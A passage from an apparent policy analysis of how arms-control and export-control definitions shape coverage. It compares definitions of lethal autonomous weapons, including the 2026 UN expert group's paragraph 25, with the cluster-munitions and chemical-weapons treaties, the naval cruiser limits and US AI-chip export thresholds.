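Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on these weapons, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service points out that this definition depends on the operator's role, so a crude machine can qualify as easily as a sophisticated one. The directive also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator has selected. Its scope clause, in the text annotated by Scharre (2023), includes non-lethal force.

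China proposed a much narrower definition in a 2018 working paper. To count as autonomous, a weapon must have all five of these traits: it is lethal, no person intervenes or has control at any stage of its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

Britain's earlier military doctrine used "autonomous" only for systems that could understand "higher-level intent", meaning the purpose behind an order as well as the order itself. The Congressional Research Service describes this as requiring human-level cognition.

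The table applies the three definitions to invented weapons.

| Weapon | US directive | China's five traits | Britain's earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that follows the one tank a soldier picked | Semi-autonomous | Not covered | Not covered |
| Drone that circles an area and attacks any radar it detects, unless its crew calls it back | Autonomous | Not covered, because the crew can stop it | Not covered, because it understands no orders |
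| Robot that is told to secure a valley, works out how, chooses its targets and obeys an order to stop | Autonomous | Not covered, because a person can stop it | Covered |
| Swarm that nobody can stop, that attacks whatever it meets and that teaches itself new tactics | Autonomous | Covered | Not covered, unless it understands orders |

The circling drone is the most important case because armies already use weapons like it, and only the American definition covers it. China's definition covers almost nothing that an army would want, because a weapon that attacks regardless of its target is useless for most purposes and the laws of war already forbid it. China could therefore support a ban on using LAWS, as it did in 2018, without giving up any weapon it was likely to want. In the simple model above, a treaty with that definition might have a good chance of adoption but would have coverage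 close to zero.

The broad US definition restricts the government less than it seems to. The directive requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the military develops and fields them, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that US policy does not prohibit LAWS. A government can more easily accept a broad definition when it has written the accompanying duties itself.

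### From the rolling text to paragraph 25

In November 2024 the experts provisionally agreed to describe a LAWS as an "integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without a human user's intervention. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this wording similar to the American directive's. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising the draft, which delegates called the rolling text.

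By December 2025 the definition no longer included "and/or", so a system had to both identify and select a target, as well as engage it, to count as an autonomous weapon. Suppose a soldier marks ten tanks and a drone chooses which one to hit. The drone selects the target but arguably does not identify it, so the earlier wording covers the drone more clearly than the later wording does.

The group adopted its final report by consensus late on 4 September 2026, after negotiations that the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) calls intense. Paragraph 25 sets out what a LAWS is. Delegates call it a "characterisation" because they did not mean it as a final legal definition. The table compares this wording with the December version in the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025).

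| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts connect | "functionally integrated combination" | "operating together" | Disputed, possibly wider |
| What the system does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Little change |
| Lethality | In the name "lethal autonomous weapon system" | Also "in a way that results in loss of life" | Narrower for weapons that cannot kill |
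| The missing person | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "a human being operating the system" | Little change |
| Targets set by people | A system still counts if a person sets the target's parameters | The same, but a system is out if personnel determine the specific target or group | Narrower, or at least more explicit |
| Non-lethal use | Does not exclude a system | Does not exclude a system | None |
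| Later changes | Future understandings could modify it or exclude certain types of system | Remains open to future understandings | None yet |

Three qualifications therefore survived in some form, in sub-paragraphs 25(a), (b) and (c). An automatic transcript published by the United Nations shows that the Chair explained for the record how the group understood the paragraph, a few hours before its adoption. His explanations are useful evidence of what the words mean, but a government that later dislikes them can point out that they are not in the paragraph itself.

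### What a weapon can do and what its maker intended

India wanted to replace "can" with "designed to", which would have limited the text to weapons whose makers meant them to find and attack targets on their own. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 31 August debate, Ireland calls this another loophole, and Mexico warns that it would exclude a whole range of weapons.

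The Chair's recorded understanding supports the position of Ireland and Mexico. In his reading, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and neither what a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. He added that the group had considered proposals to include such criteria and had not adopted them.

A drone might normally need its operator's approval for each target but have a setting that lets it attack alone. If the definition said "designed to", the manufacturer could say that it built the drone for supervised use and added the setting for emergencies, whereas "capable of" covers the drone regardless of intent. Weapon designs are usually secret, so a test based on intent would have left each government to classify its own weapons, much as New York City's employers decided for themselves whether the hiring law applied to them.

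### Loss of life

Lethality was harder to settle. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* says that in September 2025 some participants objected that lethality is an effect of using a weapon rather than a characteristic of it. At the time, the Chair kept the word "lethal", explained that it meant the capacity to kill a person, and added that a system still counted if somebody used it only to injure people or damage objects.

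In August 2026 South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" or similar words to the opening sentence. Australia, Israel, Japan and Greece supported this, and the Chair said that some delegations would not accept the paragraph without such wording. Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the definition if a civilian lost a limb in an attack but survived. Belgium worried that cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons might not be covered, and said that accepting the word "lethal" at all had already been a major concession. Switzerland suggested "with force" instead, which Canada and Denmark preferred and Norway could accept.

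The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", gave the first group most of what it wanted. Panama's example should still be covered, because the Chair understands the word "capable" to apply to the manner of engagement as well. An armed drone that could kill counts even if it only wounds someone or destroys an empty truck. Belgium's concern is more serious, because a machine that chooses targets and can only blind their sensors or shut down their computers probably falls outside the definition. Disabling a hospital's power supply could kill patients indirectly, but it is arguable whether that would "result in" loss of life.

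### Targets that a person has chosen

Sub-paragraph (a) deals with how much of the target selection a person can do before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. Its first sentence keeps a system in scope if people have only chosen a set of potential targets or described their characteristics, so a drone told to attack any tank in a valley is still covered. The second sentence, added after the December text, excludes a system when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets", such as a missile that follows one chosen tank.

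The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had urged governments not to narrow the paragraph's scope. The ICRC, Panama and Bangladesh wanted the second sentence to refer to a "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that "specific group" could let a machine pick individuals from a broad category. The Chair kept his wording but recorded an understanding that largely meets the objection. Under that understanding, a particular formation that the personnel have identified is a specific group, but a class of targets from which the system itself chooses is not.

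Delegations still read the exclusion differently. According to the United Nations transcript of the 1 September debate, Norway would apply it to a single vehicle with a known licence plate, or to "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". If an operator named three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, Norway would still count the weapon as autonomous. Israel argued that what matters is who determines the target, and that a person who has named specific targets has already made the critical judgement. On that view, the weapon sent after the three fighters is outside the definition.

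States also disagreed about how much time may pass between choosing a target and attacking it. Brazil and Ireland worried about weapons that wait for long periods after a person has chosen the target, since a vehicle carrying soldiers when it was chosen could be carrying refugees days later. The Chair tried wording that required personnel to determine "the moment of engagement" as well. Israel wanted those words deleted. China objected that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War and that nobody can know in advance when one will go off, so the change would make the definition cover many weapons that are not autonomous. The United States suggested "timing of attack" and Britain "circumstances of engagement". Singapore suggested the "anticipated circumstances", arguing that an operator can plan for the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine them. The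 understanding that the Chair recorded on 4 September covers who must choose the targets but does not limit how long before an attack they may do so.

The exclusion is also in tension with the word "capable". The two-setting drone is a LAWS because of what it can do, but the second sentence excludes it whenever the operator picks the target, so its status could change from one attack to the next. That works for a rule about particular attacks but is awkward for rules on design, testing or legal review, which have to apply before anyone knows which setting a crew will use. The sensible reading is that those duties follow from the capability and that the exclusion matters only for the attack in question, but a reluctant government could argue otherwise.

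Whether the definition covers missile defences depends on these readings. Czechia asked the group not to cover air defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets. A battery that fires at anything matching a missile's speed and path chooses from a class of targets, so the first sentence covers it. If it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft, it is capable of taking life. Czechia's best chance of excluding these systems is probably sub-paragraph (c), which leaves room for future understandings.

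### Consensus without agreement

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), international law specialist Aurel Sari calls the paragraph a mixed success. He accepts that the report is a diplomatic breakthrough but argues that the wording leaves important questions unresolved and that these will probably come up again in any negotiation.

The main example in Sari's (2026) working paper, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is the phrase "operating together". The paper quotes a Chair's draft that still referred to "functionally integrated technological components", which limited a weapon system to the parts it needed to work. Under that wording, a launcher is part of a missile system because the missile cannot fire without it, but a military weather station that sends data to the battery is not, because the battery can fire without the data.

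Several delegations disliked the phrase "functionally integrated". Israel found it ambiguous and potentially too broad, and the United States proposed a rewording. Mexico wanted to keep the original phrase, to make clear that the parts of a system need not be physically joined. The Chair replaced it with simpler words that he said had the same meaning and that governments would find easier to understand in different languages.

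Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may attack. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to list the autonomous weapon's parts beforehand. The word "capable" widens the scope further, because a sensor might count just because it could contribute to such an attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, must review new weapons for legality, and they might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon. Sari doubts that governments intended this breadth, though he does not think it is necessarily a flaw.

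Israel welcomed the new phrase because it seemed to narrow the scope, but Sari thinks it may widen it. If he is right, Israel wanted a narrower text and accepted a wider one. The phrase resembles the vague bill in the simple model above, except that no court has the job of choosing between the readings.

Turkey's statement on the last evening suggests how limited the agreement was. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that paragraph 25 was merely descriptive, that the report created no new obligations, and that "must" referred only to duties that each state already had. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

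### What the group deleted

The duties in the report were weakened more than the definition was. The December text had called on states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that could not be used lawfully. The Chair dropped a later version of that paragraph on 3 September. In the United Nations transcript for that day, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, though Brazil expected future talks to return to the issue.

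The ICRC had found two larger gaps in the draft before the final week began. The draft no longer limited LAWS to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, as earlier versions had. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a machine strikes it. The draft also did not ban weapons that target people directly. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warned that police forces might adopt them. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a definition under it would not cover a police force's use of the same machine in peacetime.

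Later that month, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said that the outcome fell well short of its expectations. It complained of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental changes that a few delegations brought forward at the last minute, but still considered the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch reached much the same conclusion in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

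Paragraph 25 is broader than the simple model would predict for a text adopted by consensus, since it covers many weapons that major powers already have or want. They probably accepted it because it committed them to little. France reminded the others that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal said that this gave everyone more flexibility. A government that would oppose a broad definition in a ban can accept one in a report that restates existing law.

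### Tools that propose targets

Paragraph 25 leaves out decision-support systems, which can sort through phone records, drone footage and other intelligence to recommend targets for a person to approve. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that Israel has reportedly used AI in this way in Gaza and that the characterisation in the rolling text would not cover it. The adopted version still excludes these systems because it applies only where no human being operating the system intervenes. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon.

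The exclusion makes more sense when the person really decides than when approval is a formality. For example, an analyst who checks a suggestion against other intelligence, and rejects it if the evidence is weak, uses the software much as earlier analysts used maps and card indexes. But in April 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, and described the system as a database that helped analysts cross-check information.

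On a literal reading, an officer who presses "approve" after 20 seconds has "determined" the target. The weapon then falls outside paragraph 25, because it attacks a specific target that a member of the personnel has authorised. A stricter reading would require the officer to have exercised some judgement. California's rules on automated decisions apply a test of that kind, but the Chair's recorded understanding contains no equivalent. Cameroon came close to asking for one when it said that human design and programming do not by themselves prove meaningful control at the moment force is used.

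The report requires human judgement and control over LAWS, and the December text also asked states to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. These measures do not apply to a tool that only makes recommendations to a person, because it is not a LAWS, even though automation bias matters most where a person is supposed to check the machine. An army could take a weapon outside the definition by adding an approval button, without making its attacks any more careful. The laws of war, including the duty to take precautions to verify that a target is military, would still apply to every strike, as they did before the talks began.

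A recommendation tool may come back into scope if it sends its results straight to a weapon. On Sari's reading of "operating together", the software that finds the target and the drone that attacks it could form a single LAWS. Australia said that the text was not meant to capture decision-support systems that merely provide information to a LAWS and offered to consider clearer wording, but "operating together" does not obviously make this exclusion clearer. The same program could therefore be part of an autonomous weapon when it sends its output to a drone but unregulated by the report when it sends that output to an officer.

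Governments that wanted a broad definition had a reason not to insist on including decision-support software. It is already in use and is hard to separate from ordinary intelligence work, and trying to include it would have given more delegations a reason to block the report. But if most targets chosen by machines are approved by a person who rarely disagrees, much of the harm the talks were meant to prevent will come from systems the definition excludes.

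### The review conference of November 2026

Support for negotiating had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 had done so a year later. During the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

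JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the conference from authorising treaty negotiations. Support for negotiations might have been enough under majority voting. Neither government needed to dispute the definition to block a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. At the September meeting, Russia had gone further, saying that LAWS could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

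On 21 November the conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The parties will not decide until after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Ziegler (2026) took a view closer to the ICRC's in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

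The new mandate is stronger than the 2023 one, since the experts must now work on an instrument and not just its elements. But governments still settle the wording before they know whether it will bind them, which is what made paragraph 25 possible. Those that expect a binding protocol will have reason to reopen the disputes over missile defences, waiting weapons and the three named fighters, and each of the 128 parties can still refuse its consent.

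## Definitions in earlier arms control and export control

The CCW had failed before to agree on rules for a widely used weapon. In 2008 its members negotiated over cluster munitions for nearly seven weeks without agreeing on a text, and a group of states led by Norway wrote a treaty outside the forum. That treaty and several other weapons and export agreements have been in force long enough to show what happened to the items their definitions left out.

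### The exclusion in the cluster-munitions ban

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. One attack can release hundreds or thousands, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Some fail to explode and lie in fields, where they can go off when somebody steps on them or picks them up. Civilians made up 95% of the casualties in 2022, according to James Madison University's *Lithuania's Departure from CCM Sparks Concern* (2024).

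The 2008 convention, in the text published by the Parliament of Australia, bans munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes a munition that has all five of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
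- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it misses its target.
- Each has an electronic feature that makes it inactive if that mechanism fails.

This exclusion suited Germany, which makes the SMArt 155 shell, and France and Sweden, which jointly developed the BONUS shell. Each shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire at an armoured vehicle if they find one. All three countries joined the treaty. The American CBU-97 bomb works in a similar way but releases 40 warheads that each weigh less than four kilograms, so the treaty bans it. Saudi-led forces used a version of this bomb in Yemen, where some of the warheads failed to explode.

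Because a munition must have all five features to be excluded, the ban stays broad. Some governments had wanted a simpler exclusion for submunitions that fail less than 1% of the time. The Israeli M85, which has a self-destruct mechanism, had come close to that figure in tests, but researchers who surveyed southern Lebanon after the 2006 war estimated that about 10% had failed. The negotiators chose features that an engineer can count, weigh or find in a design drawing, rather than a failure rate, which depends on who runs the test.

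Most of the protection comes from the limit on the number of submunitions in each weapon. A common type of older artillery shell holds 88 submunitions. If 5% fail, a hundred such shells leave 440 unexploded submunitions on the ground. A hundred SMArt shells with the same failure rate leave ten. Ukraine has received both SMArt and BONUS shells since 2022, and no record has emerged of them causing civilian casualties on anything like the scale of the older weapons. The evidence is imperfect, since investigators can struggle to trace an injury to one kind of shell on a battlefield full of explosives. Still, the exclusion seems to have reduced the treaty's coverage very little.

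Most of the coverage lost by the Convention on Cluster Munitions comes from states that never joined. Mines Action Canada counts 112 parties and 12 further signatories in 2026. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine are not parties. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine both used cluster munitions in 2024 and 2025, and that the United States announced at least seven transfers of the weapons to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Lithuania, which had never made or used cluster munitions, left the treaty in March 2025 because it feared Russia. Human Rights Watch (2026) says civilian casualties are rising.

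In 2011, CCW members considered a narrower definition that might have attracted some of these states. The proposed protocol, backed by the United States, would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. Many parties to the 2008 treaty opposed it because it would have legitimized newer ones, and the talks collapsed. Narrowing the text created opponents in this case, whereas the simple model above assumes that it only removes them. Governments that already had a broad ban saw the narrow one as a step backwards.

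An AI law could copy this method by exempting models that combine several safety features. But a shell keeps its features after it leaves the factory, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals. The exempt shells also illustrate a risk of dividing a subject between treaties. The cluster-munitions ban exempts them partly because they find their own targets, and that same ability could make them autonomous weapons under paragraph 25.

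### A purpose test for toxic chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a much broader definition. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on life processes. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The convention therefore allows a waterworks to keep chlorine for treating water but bans the use of chlorine in a bomb.

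The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or their ingredients, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. Chlorine is on none of the lists.

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not include Novichoks at the time, but the agent was already a chemical weapon under the convention's general definition because poisoning the Skripals was not a permitted purpose, so investigators did not have to match it to a listed formula.

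Adding Novichoks to Schedule 1 brought them under the rules on declaration and verification. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made one proposal and Russia made another. Russia and Burundi each objected to one of the two resulting decisions by the treaty's executive council, so both went to the full conference, according to CBW Events (2019). Russia then revised part of its proposal, and the conference approved both in November 2019 without a vote. According to Costanzi Research, the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, more than two years after the attack. They were the first changes to the lists, and the OPCW (2020), the body that runs the treaty, pointed out that the convention had no explicit rules on how members should declare newly added chemicals.

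The lists were soon out of date again. The agent used against the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020 appears to have come from a group of Novichoks that the new entries did not cover, although the general definition covered it.

Despite this broad definition, the treaty had 193 member states at the end of 2019, and only three states had neither signed nor ratified it, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*. Three concessions made the definition acceptable. First, the treaty's permitted purposes protect industry, farming, medicine and research, and the main association of American chemical companies supported the treaty. Second, governments kept the right to use tear gas and similar riot-control agents for law enforcement, though not as a method of warfare. Third, routine inspections depend mainly on the lists, so most businesses that handle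 something poisonous are never inspected. The ban covers almost everything, but the burdensome duties apply to much less, as in the tiered bill in the simple model.

The law-enforcement exception made the convention's coverage less clear. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 of them died. Members disagreed for years about whether the exception allowed such chemicals. They decided only in December 2021, by a vote, that using them as aerosols for law enforcement is inconsistent with the convention.

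Broad coverage also does not guarantee compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, including chlorine. UNIDIR (2022), a UN research institute, asks whether the Novichok amendment solved the convention's compliance problems or only masked them temporarily. Even so, members had destroyed every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in all, by July 2023.

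A purpose test suits AI in that it needs no revision when the technology changes. A law against using any AI system to make a nerve agent would cover a small distilled model as well as a huge one. But the test is harder to apply before anyone has done harm. An inspector who finds a tonne of sarin can infer what it is for, because no peaceful purpose needs that much. A language model has no equivalent quantity, and the same copy can help both a vaccine laboratory and a poisoner. Schedule 1 is also tolerable because its chemicals, unlike the most capable AI models, have almost no commercial value.

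### Cruisers built to the Washington limit

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to numerical limits on their total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. For smaller warships such as cruisers, they limited only each ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so a navy could build as many of these as it could afford.

The negotiators set the limit just above Britain's newest cruisers, the Hawkins class, which displaced a little under 10,000 tons and had 7.5-inch guns. As a result, no navy had to give up an existing cruiser, just as no AI developer had crossed 10^26 FLOP when President Biden chose that figure. Most cruisers of the time were much smaller and had 6-inch guns, but within a decade all five navies had ships at or near the maximum.

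| Country | Class | First ship in service | Approximate displacement (tons) | Main guns (about 8-inch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Kent | 1928 | 9,800 | 8 |
| France | Duquesne | 1928 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Italy | Trento | 1928 | 10,300 | 8 |
| Japan | Myōkō | 1928 | 11,000 | 10 |
| United States | Pensacola | 1929 | 9,100 | 10 |

A navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser risked meeting a 10,000-ton one, so the treaty's maximum became the standard. Some ships exceeded it, including Italy's later Zara class, at more than 11,000 tons. The treaty had no inspectors to discover this, so other governments mostly had to trust the declared weight, even for an object as large as a warship.

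Japan also took advantage of the treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier, which excluded ships of 10,000 tons or less. It planned the carrier Ryūjō at about 8,000 tons so that the ship would not count towards its quota. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 ended that exemption. It also limited how many cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches the United States, Britain and Japan could have. Japan responded with the Mogami class, which had fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States with the Brooklyn class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns. After leaving the treaty system, Japan replaced the Mogami class's turrets with 8-inch gun turrets, as the designers had intended.

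The 10,000-ton limit stopped a race to 15,000-ton cruisers while the treaty lasted, although it also encouraged navies to build larger cruisers than they might otherwise have wanted. A ship built to the maximum was still subject to the limit. A compute threshold in an AI law determines who has duties, not how large a model may be, so a developer that stops just below it avoids those duties. Designing to the threshold therefore weakens an AI law more than building to the maximum weakened the naval treaty.

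The slow pace of shipbuilding also helped the naval treaty. A cruiser took several years to build, other countries could usually see that construction had started, and the treaty was based on a twenty-year service life for battleships. A developer can train an AI model in a few months, with little visible from outside the building.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest recent evidence of designing to a line comes from American export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied to a chip only if it passed two tests at once:

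- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia's A100 chip can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Officials appear to have set both thresholds just low enough to include this chip.

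Because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid it by changing either feature. It reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processor unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same to the faster H100 to make the H800. Slower links hamper training, in which thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, but engineers can partly work around this. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

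A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, the processing score divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. According to analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, officials did not lower the score threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 instead because that would have covered gaming chips and discontinued products that nobody was worried about, whereas density helps to separate new designs from old ones.

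A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Exports of a second group of chips to China required advance notice to BIS, which could object. This group included chips below those thresholds that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
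|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free to sell | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free to sell | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free to sell | Free to sell |
| L20 | 1,912 | Under 100 | 3.1 | Free to sell | Free to sell |
| L2 | 1,544 | Under 100 | 5.2 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

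According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density test would cover the A800 and H800. Both chips score above 4,800 in the table, so dropping the link-speed test was enough to cover them. The density test mattered more for the chips Nvidia would design next.

Nvidia's next designs were the H20, L20 and L2. The H20's score is about 1% below 2,400 and its density about 9% below 3.2. The L20's density is just below 3.2. The L2 is denser than that but escapes the controls because its score is just under 1,600. The chip-research newsletter SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

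The H20's low density is partly due to how the formula counts the chip's area. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that only 78 of the chip's 144 processing blocks are active. According to CSET, officials said that the processor's entire area counts, so the inactive silicon seems to lower the density without making the chip less useful. Since BIS no longer tested link speed, Nvidia could also give the H20 links of 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice as fast as the A800's.

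The second rule was still much more effective than the first. An H800 has the same processing score as an H100, while an H20 has about 15% of it, so a Chinese company needs more than six H20s to match the raw computation of one H100. The H100's advantage is much smaller in running a finished model, because producing text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, and SemiAnalysis estimated that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. BIS had aimed its measure at training, and such a measure covers less of what matters as companies use more computing power on reasoning after training.

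The government later relied less on the limits. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, then reversed itself that summer. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider licences case by case for chips such as the H200, according to Baker McKenzie, although the H200 is far above the limits. BIS required a laboratory to test every shipment first. In November, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and then stopped shipping them. Liu, in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, describes the company's plan to begin shipping another chip made for Chinese customers by the end of 2026.

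Part of this experience should carry over to AI models. A company with a lot of money at stake will study a published threshold and may find the cheapest feature to change to avoid it, especially when the law covers only products that meet several criteria at once. But chips are easier to regulate than models. Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, and a laboratory can check them before a shipment leaves. Nobody can test a finished model to find out how many operations its developer used to train it.

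### Renting chips in other countries

CSET noticed another gap in 2023. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent one from a data centre abroad, because the rule covered exports of objects and renting sent only data across the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since closed part of this gap. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

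Under the new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that power is significant when the processing scores of the chips involved total more than 12 million.

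That is about 760 H100s, or roughly 5,070 H20s. At 40% of their peak speed, the H100s perform about 3×10^17 operations a second. A customer just below the threshold could match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, and reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP in just over a year. The rule therefore slows the training of large models on chips rented from one provider, but customers can still train smaller ones.

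Operators could get round a limit on each data centre by using several. BIS anticipated this and adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as a single whole. The definition of a link now matters as much as the numerical limit. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers from the rest. This may be ordinary compliance, but a provider designing its business to stay just within the limit would start the same way.

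The same rule removed an export category for the trained weights of AI models. A January 2025 rule had created the category, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. American export law now defines in detail the chips used to train models but has no specific category for the trained models. The last attempt to write an export control for dangerous software makes that choice easier to understand.

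### The control on "intrusion software"

The 2011 Arab uprisings revealed that repressive governments were using Western spyware against their critics. Britain and France wanted to restrict its export, according to Roll Call's *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers* (2016). In December 2013 they persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, to add a control on "intrusion software". The main targets were firms such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments.

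To meet the definition, software had to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program would run instructions from outside. Spyware meets both conditions, but so can the tools of a security tester who has permission to break into a client's network.

The drafters knew about this problem. They controlled the products used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports, based on discussions with experts involved in the drafting, that the negotiators had tried to protect legitimate businesses and researchers. The distinction allowed a researcher to send a sample of malicious code to a colleague without a licence.

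It worked badly because researchers also need the delivery tools. According to an article at Just Security, there may be no real difference between an auditor's rootkit (software that hides inside a system) and the tool she uses to install it. The control also covered "technology" for developing intrusion software, which could include a written explanation of how to exploit a flaw. Reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it often requires the same information as exploiting it.

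Few people outside government objected until the United States proposed adding the control to its own law in May 2015. The proposal drew what the Export Compliance Training Institute calls a "deluge" of comments. In one hypothetical case, a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in a foreign company's product but cannot tell the company at once because she needs a licence. Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reported that BIS dropped the proposal within months.

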